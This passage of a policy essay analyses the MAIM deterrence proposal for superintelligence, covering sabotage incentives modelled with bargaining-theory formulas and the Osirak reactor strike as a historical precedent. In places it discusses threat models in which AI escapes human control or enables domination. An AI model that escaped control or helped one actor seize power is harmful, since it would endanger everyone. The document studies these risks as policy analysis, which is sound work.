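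| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | They will as they come to understand the stakes |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider most comparisons of this kind unhelpful. They describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and say that the case for MAIM depends on features particular to AI. To retaliate under MAD, a state has to know who attacked it and still have weapons left. Under MAIM, a state acts against a threatening project before anyone has attacked, when it knows whose project it is and its own hackers and missiles are intact. The developer has reason to fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible.

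Wildeford and Delaney seem to have pictured one country's AI attacking another country, which then tries to hit back. A commenter defending MAIM replied that it concerns attacks on AI projects, whoever or whatever carries them out, and that sabotaging a rival's project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. This is a good answer on attribution and surviving a first strike.

This answer creates a difficulty elsewhere in the proposal, because Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival realizes that the failure was deliberate and has some idea of whom to negotiate with, so a state can't easily hide its sabotage and also use it as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja have not always kept retaliation out of the proposal either. In *Time*, they wrote that the United States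 should make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation."

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, rather than to MAD. The Iran comparison fits better in one respect, because both MAIM and those efforts aim to stop a state from building something, whereas under MAD both sides may own the weapons as long as they don't fire them. But Iran had no comparable way to stop American weapons programs, so the case involves a strong state restraining a weaker one, not the mutual restraint that MAIM describes.

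Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that MAIM has less to achieve than MAD. MAD has had to help prevent nuclear war for generations, while MAIM would need to hold off superintelligence only for some years. Even so, states would have to recognize a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that seeing what rivals are doing is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney add that fear of a nuclear response might deter the saboteur.

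### Is MAIM a description or a recommendation?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs a claim about how states will behave with one about how they should. The defender in the comments conceded that the paper could have been clearer. Zvi Mowshowitz separates the two claims in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. The descriptive claim is that a crude form of MAIM exists by default, because the largest training runs need huge, conspicuous sites that any one major rival could disable. The recommendation is that governments should deliberately preserve and improve this arrangement.

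The recommendation requires more of governments than the description does. Technology might eventually let developers train powerful models with fewer chips, or with chips spread over many places. According to the defender, states that value stability might then agree to keep their chips concentrated anyway, and to disclose how many they have and what they use them for. They would give up some security and convenience to remain easy to sabotage.

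Even if the description is accurate, a government might reasonably want to escape MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney sketch how the United States could try, by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its AI projects, and concealing their progress. They admit this is risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination. They also observe that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, which Americans who hope AI will make the world more liberal and democratic may not want. Critics at home could call any deal with China a surrender to blackmail.

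The people who proposed MAIM have given different answers about whether it already exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that it is the default regime. In *Time*, they wrote that they expect it to become the default as governments recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and not claiming that China was already talking this way.

The later, more cautious versions are easier to defend. A data center can be vulnerable today even if nobody has thought about attacking it, but a threat deters only those who expect someone to carry it out. According to Mowshowitz, each major power would have to believe that another major power takes superintelligence seriously, that this rival would act to stop an attempt to build it, and that the attempt would then end in successful sabotage or total war. States have often doubted such things.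 North Korea, for example, bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think that governments will come to accept the idea. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them, even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that their Chinese counterparts do too. They also note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

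Some work in this direction has appeared since, including Stokes's 2026 report on ways to keep China from reaching AGI first. But Chinese leaders would hold back because they expected to be sabotaged, and one analyst's list of American options is little evidence of whether they expect that.

### How the standoff would end

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes MAIM after rejecting some other strategies, including a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI. Its main objection to a moratorium is that states cannot reliably check whether others are complying, and the reward for cheating would be enormous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. Under MAIM, states first have the means to stop a violator, and may then reach an agreement.

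They also reject a race for monopoly, in which the United States would build superintelligence first through something like a new Manhattan Project and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks told Frazier that such a project could not stay secret. A trillion-dollar data center in the desert would be visible by satellite, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. China had also become a much closer competitor over the previous year, so the United States could not count on a comfortable lead.

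*Superintelligence Strategy* outlines where a US project to monopolize advanced AI might lead. China might sabotage it, which risks escalation. If China does not, one side pulls ahead and starts a recursion. If that side loses control, everyone could die. If it keeps control and produces a decisive weapon, it can crush its rival. Even a controlled recursion that yields no such weapon could cause a crisis, because the rival would treat the attempt as a bid for domination. The paper describes extreme escalation as the typical outcome.

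Mowshowitz finds this too pessimistic. China would have to fear superintelligence enough to risk war before anyone had built it, and states have rarely launched such attacks even when they had good strategic reasons to. The objection is reasonable, but it weakens the case for MAIM as much as it supports the monopoly strategy. If China would let an American Manhattan Project go ahead, the United States has little reason to fear sabotage or hold back.

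If the threats work, both countries would slow down. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence holds back a state's own AI as well as its rival's, whereas a race speeds up both. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks suggested that competition would shift to areas such as robotics, chipmaking and drones. He compared this with the Cold War, when the superpowers kept competing but stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly.

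*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against letting the standoff last for decades. It predicts that states which want the benefits of more capable AI will accept inspections, because inspections would reduce the risk of sabotage. Verification that both sides can rely on would then replace spying and threats. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might eventually permit a project aimed at superintelligence on more agreeable terms, for instance if several countries ran it together or clearly shared the benefits, but he expected that to come much later.

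Barnett and Scher instead hope to turn the standoff into an international system that can halt frontier AI development on demand, and then to use that system, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that going further is safe. They rate the risk of war under a sabotage regime as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They also warn that even if the United States and China could assure each other that neither would seek domination, companies and governments in both countries could still rush toward superintelligence for the money.

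## When would a state gain by attacking, and when would the threat restrain a reckless rival?

A state gains by attacking a rival's AI project when the danger the attack removes outweighs the risk of war it creates. Whether the threat of an attack restrains the rival depends instead on how likely the rival thinks an attack is to succeed, and on how much more it would lose by being stopped than by stopping on its own. The rival may therefore ignore a threat that the other state would gain by carrying out.

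### Why rivals that could bargain may still fight

Both sides would usually do better with a deal than a war. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields an income of 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of that income. Each can then expect 40 a year from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them 50. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls the failure to reach such a deal the inefficiency puzzle of war.

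In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main answers to this puzzle. One is that states hide what they know. Before its 1904 war with Japan, Russia refused to compromise because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan knew its army was better than the Russians thought, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AI developers face a similar problem, because showing a rival how far a project has got may also show it how to catch up.

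The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side hides anything. States may have reason to break an agreement later, and no higher authority can hold them to it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

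Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power creates the same problem. In the example above, suppose one state's chance of winning will rise next year from 50 to 90 percent. After that, the declining state could expect only 8 a year from a war, so the rising state would not have to offer it more. Even if the rising state handed over the whole territory this year, the declining state would collect 180 over eleven years of peace, compared with 440 from fighting now. To prevent a war, the rising state would have to promise to give more than 8 a year after the shift. Powell argues that if the shift is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break that promise. The declining state expects this, so it fights before the shift happens.

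Superintelligence could produce an extreme shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two answers to AI and finds the commitment problem more worrying.

Unlike ordinary economic growth, however, an AI project requires somebody to decide to build it, and a rival can aim its threats at that decision. If a state promises not to build superintelligence, inspectors may also be able to check that promise while the rival can still respond, but a promise about how to use a finished superintelligence would have to hold after the rival had lost the power to respond.

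Better information would not always prevent war. Powell points out that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more confident that it faced an enemy it would rather fight than satisfy. Inspectors who confirmed a government's worst fears about a rival's AI project might likewise make an attack more likely.

Striking first may also bring an advantage. Fearon shows that no agreement will hold if this advantage exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose a state wins 70 percent of the time if it attacks first and 40 percent if it waits, and each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of what is at stake. The advantage of 30 points then exceeds the combined losses of 20, so under any deal at least one side would gain by attacking. Two countries that could each cripple the other's data centers might be in this position, since the first to strike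 would keep its own project running. But the victim could still retaliate with its surviving hackers and missiles, so the advantage should be smaller than it is for gunslingers, who can kill an opponent before he shoots back.

### When an attack would pay

A short formula can show what the attacker has to weigh. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities.

- **s** is the chance that the attack works, meaning that it removes the danger from the project.
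- **p** is the chance that the project would otherwise let its owner dominate the attacker, and **D** is what the attacker would lose.
- **q** is the chance that the project would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and **C** is the attacker's loss from that.
- **e** is the chance that the attack starts a war, and **W** is the cost of the war.
- **k** is the direct cost of the attack, including the diplomatic damage.

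Attacking is better than doing nothing if:

s(pD + qC) > eW + k

Suppose the attack has an even chance of working (s = 0.5). Left alone, the project would have a 40 percent chance of leading to domination, which would be a loss of 60, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 100. The expected loss from leaving it alone is 24 + 20 = 44, and the attack removes half, or 22. If war would be a loss of 100 and the direct loss from attacking is 2, the state gains by attacking only if the chance of war is below 20 percent.

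The table changes some of these assumptions and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Attack pays if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The attacker sees no risk of catastrophe (q = 0) | 10% |
| The attacker sees no risk of domination (p = 0) | 8% |
| The attack is half as likely to work (s = 0.25) | 9% |
| War is ten times as costly (W = 1,000) | 2% |
| Catastrophe is very likely and domination impossible (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 43% |

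The last row is close to Yudkowsky's view. He also ranks extinction by AI as worse than a nuclear exchange. If war is counted as a loss of 50 instead of 100, the limit in that row rises to 86 percent. Most of the disagreement about airstrikes can therefore come from different estimates of q and W, even among people who reason the same way.

A state that attacks its rival but continues its own project still faces a risk of catastrophe. If its own project is just as dangerous, it should count only preventing the rival's domination as a benefit of the attack, which lowers the limit to 10 percent. This is a weakness of plans to stop only China, and a reason to favor a treaty that also binds the attacker.

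The formula compares one attack with doing nothing, but a state could also choose a milder attack. Suppose a cyberattack has a 20 percent chance of working, a 2 percent chance of starting a war and a direct cost of 1. Its expected net benefit is 5.8. A missile strike with a 50 percent chance of working and a 15 percent chance of starting a war has an expected net benefit of 5, so the state would do slightly better with the cyberattack, even though it is less likely to work. Over a longer period the comparison might change. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight when deterring an opponent year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A government that expected to sabotage every new project indefinitely might prefer to fight for the same reason.

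Whether a state attacks depends on what it believes about p and q. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and so to put both p and q near zero and see no point in attacking. They think this complacency makes preventive war less likely, although it also leaves governments less prepared for AI that escapes control. They expect an attack to become much more tempting if a rival's intelligence recursion were visibly under way. Estimates of p and q could then rise within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate.

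A country can also make itself a less attractive target. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the AI industry more resilient, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Resilience lowers s in the formula, but it also makes a threat less frightening to the builder, which is a problem if the builder is reckless.

### When a threat would stop the builder

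The builder has its own calculation. Let p and q keep their meanings, let **G** be the builder's gain from dominance, and let **L** be the weight it puts on a catastrophe. Let **r** be the chance that rivals disable the project, and **c** what the builder loses if they do. If stopping is worth zero, the builder continues when:

(1 − r)(pG − qL) > rc

With p = 0.4, q = 0.2, G = 100 and c = 30, a builder that weighs a catastrophe as heavily as dominance (L = 100) values an undisturbed project at 40 − 20 = 20 and stops once r passes 0.40. A builder that puts no weight on catastrophe (L = 0) values the project at 40 and stops only once r passes 0.57.

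A reckless builder is therefore harder to deter, but sabotage can still deter it by threatening the dominance it wants. Concern for other people would stop the builder without any threat. With L at 200, the project is worth nothing to the builder even if nobody interferes, and a government that counted the losses of everyone on Earth would presumably set L far higher.

Optimism has much the same effect as indifference. A builder with L = 100 that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent instead of 20 values the project at 35 and carries on until r passes 0.54. Its rivals could try to change its mind with evidence about the risks, but that evidence wouldn't sway a builder that didn't care.

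The two formulas are linked because a project cannot be more likely to fail from an attack than the attack is to succeed. If an attack works half the time, r is at most 0.50, even when the builder is certain that the attack will come. The cautious builder would stop if it put the chance of an attack above 80 percent, which makes r more than 0.40. The reckless one would carry on even if it were certain of an attack. With the numbers used above, its rival would then gain by attacking if the chance of war was below 20 percent, and the attack would follow even though neither government had miscalculated.

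Rivals could avoid this outcome by making attacks more reliable (with c at 30, s would have to exceed 0.57) or by raising the cost of being attacked (with s at 0.50, c would have to exceed 40). Several countries might also attack. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a project can expect to be disabled if any one rival finds it unacceptable. If three rivals each had an independent 30 percent chance of disabling it, r would be about 0.66, enough to stop even the reckless builder. Real attacks would not be fully independent, though, since a defense that keeps out one country's hackers will often keep out another's.

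### When sabotage costs no more than stopping

Whether the builder continues depends heavily on c. If c is zero, the right side of the formula is zero, and the builder continues whenever the project is worth something and has any chance of surviving. Even a 99 percent chance of sabotage would not deter it. Rehman and his RAND colleagues raise this objection against MAIM.

One reply is that c is unlikely to be zero. A developer that drops a forbidden training run can still use its data center for ordinary services, but not if a missile has destroyed it. A cyberattack that spoils a training run without damaging the building harms the developer much less, so the objection is stronger against the quiet sabotage that MAIM's supporters prefer.

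Rivals can also threaten punishment, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest doing so long before the project is running. In the example, a threat that raised c from 30 to 60 would lower the reckless builder's limit from 0.57 to 0.40, making that builder as easy to deter as the cautious one. But attacks on other industries or the armed forces are more likely to start a war, so the threat may be harder to believe.

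I find it more promising to make stopping worth something.

The formula sets the value of stopping at zero, but a builder might gain from stopping if its rivals also stopped or shared the benefits of safer AI. Suppose stopping is worth 10 and c is zero. The cautious builder, which values its project at 20, now stops once r passes 0.50, and the reckless one stops once r passes 0.75. Both thresholds are high but well short of certainty.

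The same reasoning works in reverse if the rival keeps building. Suppose that a builder whose project ends, whether by choice or by sabotage, has a 40 percent chance of losing 60 to a dominant rival, and that finishing the project would prevent this. The builder then expects to lose 24 if it stops or is sabotaged, which gives it another reason to continue. With c back at 30, even the cautious builder continues unless r exceeds 0.59. A careful government that expects its rival to race is thus slightly harder to deter than a reckless one that expects its rival to stop.

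### Could a promise of restraint remove the reason to attack?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals by promising never to use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They model this as a game between the United States and one rival. The United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The United States first signals restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which hurts both sides and ends the game. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to crush the rival. An aggressive United States would gain from doing so, and the rival would lose more than in a war.

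Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal:

| Signal | Example | Can it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| A cost that falls only on a state that breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, if the cost is large enough |
| A cost up front, whatever happens later | Mobilizing troops | No |
| A continuing cost, whatever happens later | Maintaining a foreign base | No |
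| A cost up front that the state recovers by keeping its promise | Assets in the hands of a third party | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

The middle two fail because an aggressive United States would willingly accept those costs. It would avoid a war, wait until it had the advantage and then crush the rival anyway. The other two work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from crushing the rival. In that case even an aggressive United States would keep its promise, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the United States is aggressive.

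A penalty that large would be hard to arrange. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and a dominant country might not care much about its reputation. Patell and Guest suggest placing many American AI chips in a country outside American control. American developers could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This partly resembles MAIM, since the chips' vulnerability reassures the rival. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

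A restrained government may also turn aggressive after making the promise. In the model, the rival accepts this risk only if its probability is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being crushed. If those losses are 20 and 100, the rival tolerates a probability of up to 20 percent and attacks if it is any higher. Over several American elections, the probability could easily exceed 20 percent.

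The games assume the United States is certain to gain the decisive advantage. Real governments would doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would use it to crush them. Patell and Guest argue that weaker measures might then be enough. They discuss regular diplomacy, tighter congressional control over first strikes, and written rules requiring American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. The promise might also only need to last until the rival caught up. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war, but wants the restraint to be mutual.

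The largest omission is loss of control. A promise about how Americans would use a superintelligence offers no protection if they cannot control it. In the attacker's formula, a perfectly believable promise would reduce p to zero but leave q unchanged, and the attacker would still gain by attacking if the chance of war were below 8 percent. In the games, a preventive war also always stops the American project, which makes attacking look better than it may be.

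### When states might pause without a threat

A state that feared catastrophe enough would stop on its own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out how much fear that would take. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it races and wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing carries no such risk. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain. They measure how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

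Their formulas give clear limits for an even race in which the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is fairly sure to win. The labels are theirs:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does. This is "Preemption."
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. This is "Trust."
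- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. This is "Safe Harmony."

Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a state a smaller advantage. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers them.

An uneven race creates a fourth possibility, "Subversion," in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader would join a mutual pause if the harm from a catastrophe exceeded about 0.04, but the laggard would join only if it exceeded about 3.1. The laggard is much harder to restrain because racing gives it a chance of winning that it would otherwise hardly have.

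Roussel and colleagues do not include sabotage, but it is easy to add. In the even race, a state that puts no weight on catastrophe can expect a safe win about 70 percent of the time if it races while its rival pauses, and half the time if both pause. So if racing brought more than a 28 percent chance of having its project disabled, the state would do better to pause too, even if losing the race were the only harm it suffered from the sabotage. That threshold is far below the 57 percent in the earlier example, because a state that pauses here keeps a fair chance of building superintelligence safely. This supports the claim, made in reply to the RAND objection, that a modest threat can work if stopping leaves the builder with something worth having.

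Rendall and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because concern about AI is rising. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and they report that the Trump administration has since declared that it will dismantle regulatory barriers to winning an AI race. Public worry is also a poor measure of L for a reckless government, which by definition gives little weight to what the public would lose.

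Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The states in their model choose only once, know how bad a catastrophe would be, and stop competing when either finishes. In reality, the loser might keep going and cause a catastrophe of its own. The model also leaves out domestic politics. A president who needs to win the next election, for example, may favor policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

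### How likely is a delay of six months?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the logic of MAIM is to slow American AI development in practice. He breaks the argument into three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He gives this a 70 percent chance.
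2. China will act against American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. He gives this 60 percent.
3. The United States will back down instead of risking a world war. He gives this 60 percent too.

Multiplying these figures gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's judgments, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, while lowering each by ten would give 15 percent.

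Delaney does not spell out the more alarming part of the estimate. The first two claims together have a 42 percent chance of being true, and the United States refuses to back down in two-fifths of those cases. That leaves a chance of about 17 percent that China delays American AI by force and the United States fights back or keeps racing. Deterrence has failed in all of those cases, though not all of them would end in war.

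Delaney gives reasons for and against each claim. China might not see the danger coming, since influential people there seem more skeptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Even a dominant United States might decide that crushing China was not worth it. On the other hand, a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to a slowdown.

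His second claim counts only delays caused by attacks, so the estimate largely leaves out the case that MAIM's supporters hope for, in which the United States foresees the sabotage and never starts racing. Delaney recognizes that the United States might do best not to race if it expected to be attacked and then to back down, but he gives no separate probability for this. Six months is also a low threshold. A delay that short might be valuable if researchers were close to making superintelligence safe, but it would do little if they needed decades.

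### Companies that no government directs

All three analyses treat each country as a single decision-maker, though in the United States private companies make many of the important AI decisions. Delaney accepts this, but expects the government to take more control if China starts attacking. Patell and Guest add that the government could buy powerful AI from companies that remain independent, and that foreign governments may see close ties between companies and the state even where few exist. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power.

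These replies help explain why China might attack, but they do less to show that a threat would restrain a company. Suppose a company shares the cautious builder's values but bears only half the loss from an attack, while its government and the public bear the rest. Its c is then 15 instead of 30, and it continues until r passes 0.57, the same limit as for the reckless state that bears the whole loss. A company can therefore be as hard to deter as a reckless government simply because others would bear much of the damage.

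Divided control can also cause trouble in the state being threatened. Powell describes wars that break out because factions within a state cannot commit to a division of power among themselves, and that would not happen if each state acted as one. A government might similarly want to accept a rival's terms but be unable to hold its companies, or its next administration, to them. The rival could still sabotage a company's data centers directly, but a threat against the country's other industries would influence the company only if its own government had the legal power to make it stop its project.

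## Did bombing the Osirak reactor stop Iraq's weapons program?

Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in a bombing raid on 7 June 1981, but Iraq kept trying to build nuclear weapons and probably tried harder than before. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Yudkowsky cites the raid as a precedent for striking data centers, and several senior officials under President George W. Bush believed it had kept the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

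### What Israel attacked

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor and a much smaller one. Iraq had asked for a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France refused to sell it. Iraq had also signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons and opened its reactors to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* quotes Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly calling the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon."

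Before bombing the reactor, Israel tried to stop the project by other means and failed. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes these attempts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israeli diplomats pressed France to cancel the sale, and Israel leaked alarming accounts of the reactor to the press. In April 1979, explosions hit a French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Assassins, presumably working for Israel, killed three scientists.

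Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to bomb the reactor before it started running, so that the attack would not release radiation. When the security cabinet met in October 1980, the deputy prime minister, the head of military intelligence and others questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether a strike would work. Begin told them that there would not be another Holocaust that century, and nobody dared oppose him openly.

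Eight F-16s bombed the reactor in less than two minutes, and all returned. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes Begin explaining that without the raid, Saddam would have made "three, four, five bombs" and Israel would have been lost.

### What the reactor could have produced

Estimates of the reactor's plutonium output varied widely. The table uses figures that Reiter collected. Its last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to accumulate 5 kilograms, which is enough for only the most sophisticated bomb designs.

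| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

Iraq would also have had to remove the plutonium without being stopped. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Reiter calculates that diverting enough material for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods, weighing up to 20 kilograms each, in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The diversion would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off.

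Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought Iraq could get around all this and might make plutonium between inspectors' visits. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, saying an Iranian air raid had made the site unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site during that time and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Reiter's argument is stronger, but Israel had reasons to worry. The French were due to manage the reactor only until 1989. Ramberg also notes that before the 1991 war Iraq tried to make a weapon from enriched uranium France had supplied, even though the IAEA was monitoring the uranium. The attempt failed, but it shows that Saddam was willing to break the rules once he thought it worthwhile. Israel had used similar deception to build its own weapons reactor at Dimona, so it had little reason to trust inspections.

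In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief published by International Security, the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on interviews with Iraqi scientists to conclude that Iraq meant to use Osirak for training, not to make plutonium for a bomb. Its scientists could have applied what they learned later if Iraq acquired a larger reactor that no one inspected. Israel was therefore right that Osirak was part of an effort to acquire nuclear weapons, but wrong about how soon the reactor would lead to one.

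### Did the raid buy time?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's program by as much as 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of that view the most careful. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Iraq also lost its main supplier because of the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterward.

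A US State Department assessment from August 1981, weeks after the raid, found that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have made it more interested in getting a bomb (quoted in The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear*, 2021).

The assessment was right about Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. In September 1981 Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and set him to work on a secret weapons program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings and to design walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving a frame they could quickly rebuild around.

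Reiter reports that after the raid the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are less reliable than they look, because much of the detail about Iraq's program comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom former colleagues and weapons inspectors have accused of exaggeration. The growth also doesn't prove that the raid caused it. But Saddam freed Jafar within three months of the raid and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli attacks, which is fairly strong evidence of a connection.

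Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons program but also pushed it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Before the raid, she writes, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized." A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build one.

Reiter disputes even the claim about the slower route. He argues that inspectors would have blocked plutonium production at Osirak anyway, so the raid closed off a route that wouldn't have worked. In his account, it left Iraq with a program that inspectors weren't watching and that could eventually make more bomb material than Osirak.

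### Why the 1991 war complicates the verdict

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans to build 1,000 in secret. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994, and expected Iraq to have enough material for one bomb by then. Then Saddam invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove his army out. Coalition aircraft bombed the nuclear sites they knew about but missed important parts of the program, which international inspectors later found and dismantled.

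Nobody can know when the secret program would have produced a weapon, but suppose it would have done so in 1994. If Osirak would otherwise have given Saddam a bomb by 1985, roughly as he hoped, the raid delayed it by nine years. But if inspectors would have stopped him from using Osirak to make a bomb, Iraq might have started enriching uranium later or not at all without the raid, in which case the raid brought a bomb closer.

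Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the National Security Council staff, argues that the raid delayed Iraq long enough for the 1991 Gulf War and the sanctions that followed to keep Saddam from ever getting a bomb. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists had not yet solved several other problems, such as shaping the explosives that compress a bomb's core. Even if Pollack is right about the delay, Israel was lucky, because Begin could not have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait nine years later and losing most of his army.

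### Why Syria did not rebuild

Israel bombed a second reactor in September 2007, at al-Kibar in Syria. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and had not yet started running it. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence, and is not known to have tried to rebuild. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

Iraq and Syria differed most in what they could do without help. Iraq lost its French supplier but still had Jafar, other trained physicists and the money to hire thousands more people. Ramberg thinks an attack can end a country's nuclear ambitions if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild, and uses Syria as the example. In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer similarly hypothesizes that countries with very little nuclear infrastructure will find rebuilding too expensive. Countries that have mastered every step of making bomb material may rebuild quickly,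 and an attack may persuade undecided leaders that they need a bomb. Countries in between could either rebuild or give up.

Iraq's program was also at an early stage in 1981, so attacking early does not guarantee success. Syria's record is also hard to interpret because civil war broke out there in 2011, less than four years after the raid, and would have disrupted any program that Syria had restarted.

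### The wider record

States have usually attacked nuclear facilities during wars. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 in *Attacking the Atom* and found that peacetime strikes delayed the target's program, though only modestly. Wartime strikes did worse, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Their 2012 article counts only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq (Osirak) and Syria. The finding of a modest delay therefore depends on two cases, one of which scholars still dispute.

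Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used statistics to ask when states attack a nuclear program or seriously consider it. They covered the years 1941 to 2000 and found three predictors:

- The two states had fought each other before.
- The state building the weapons was highly autocratic.
- The two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

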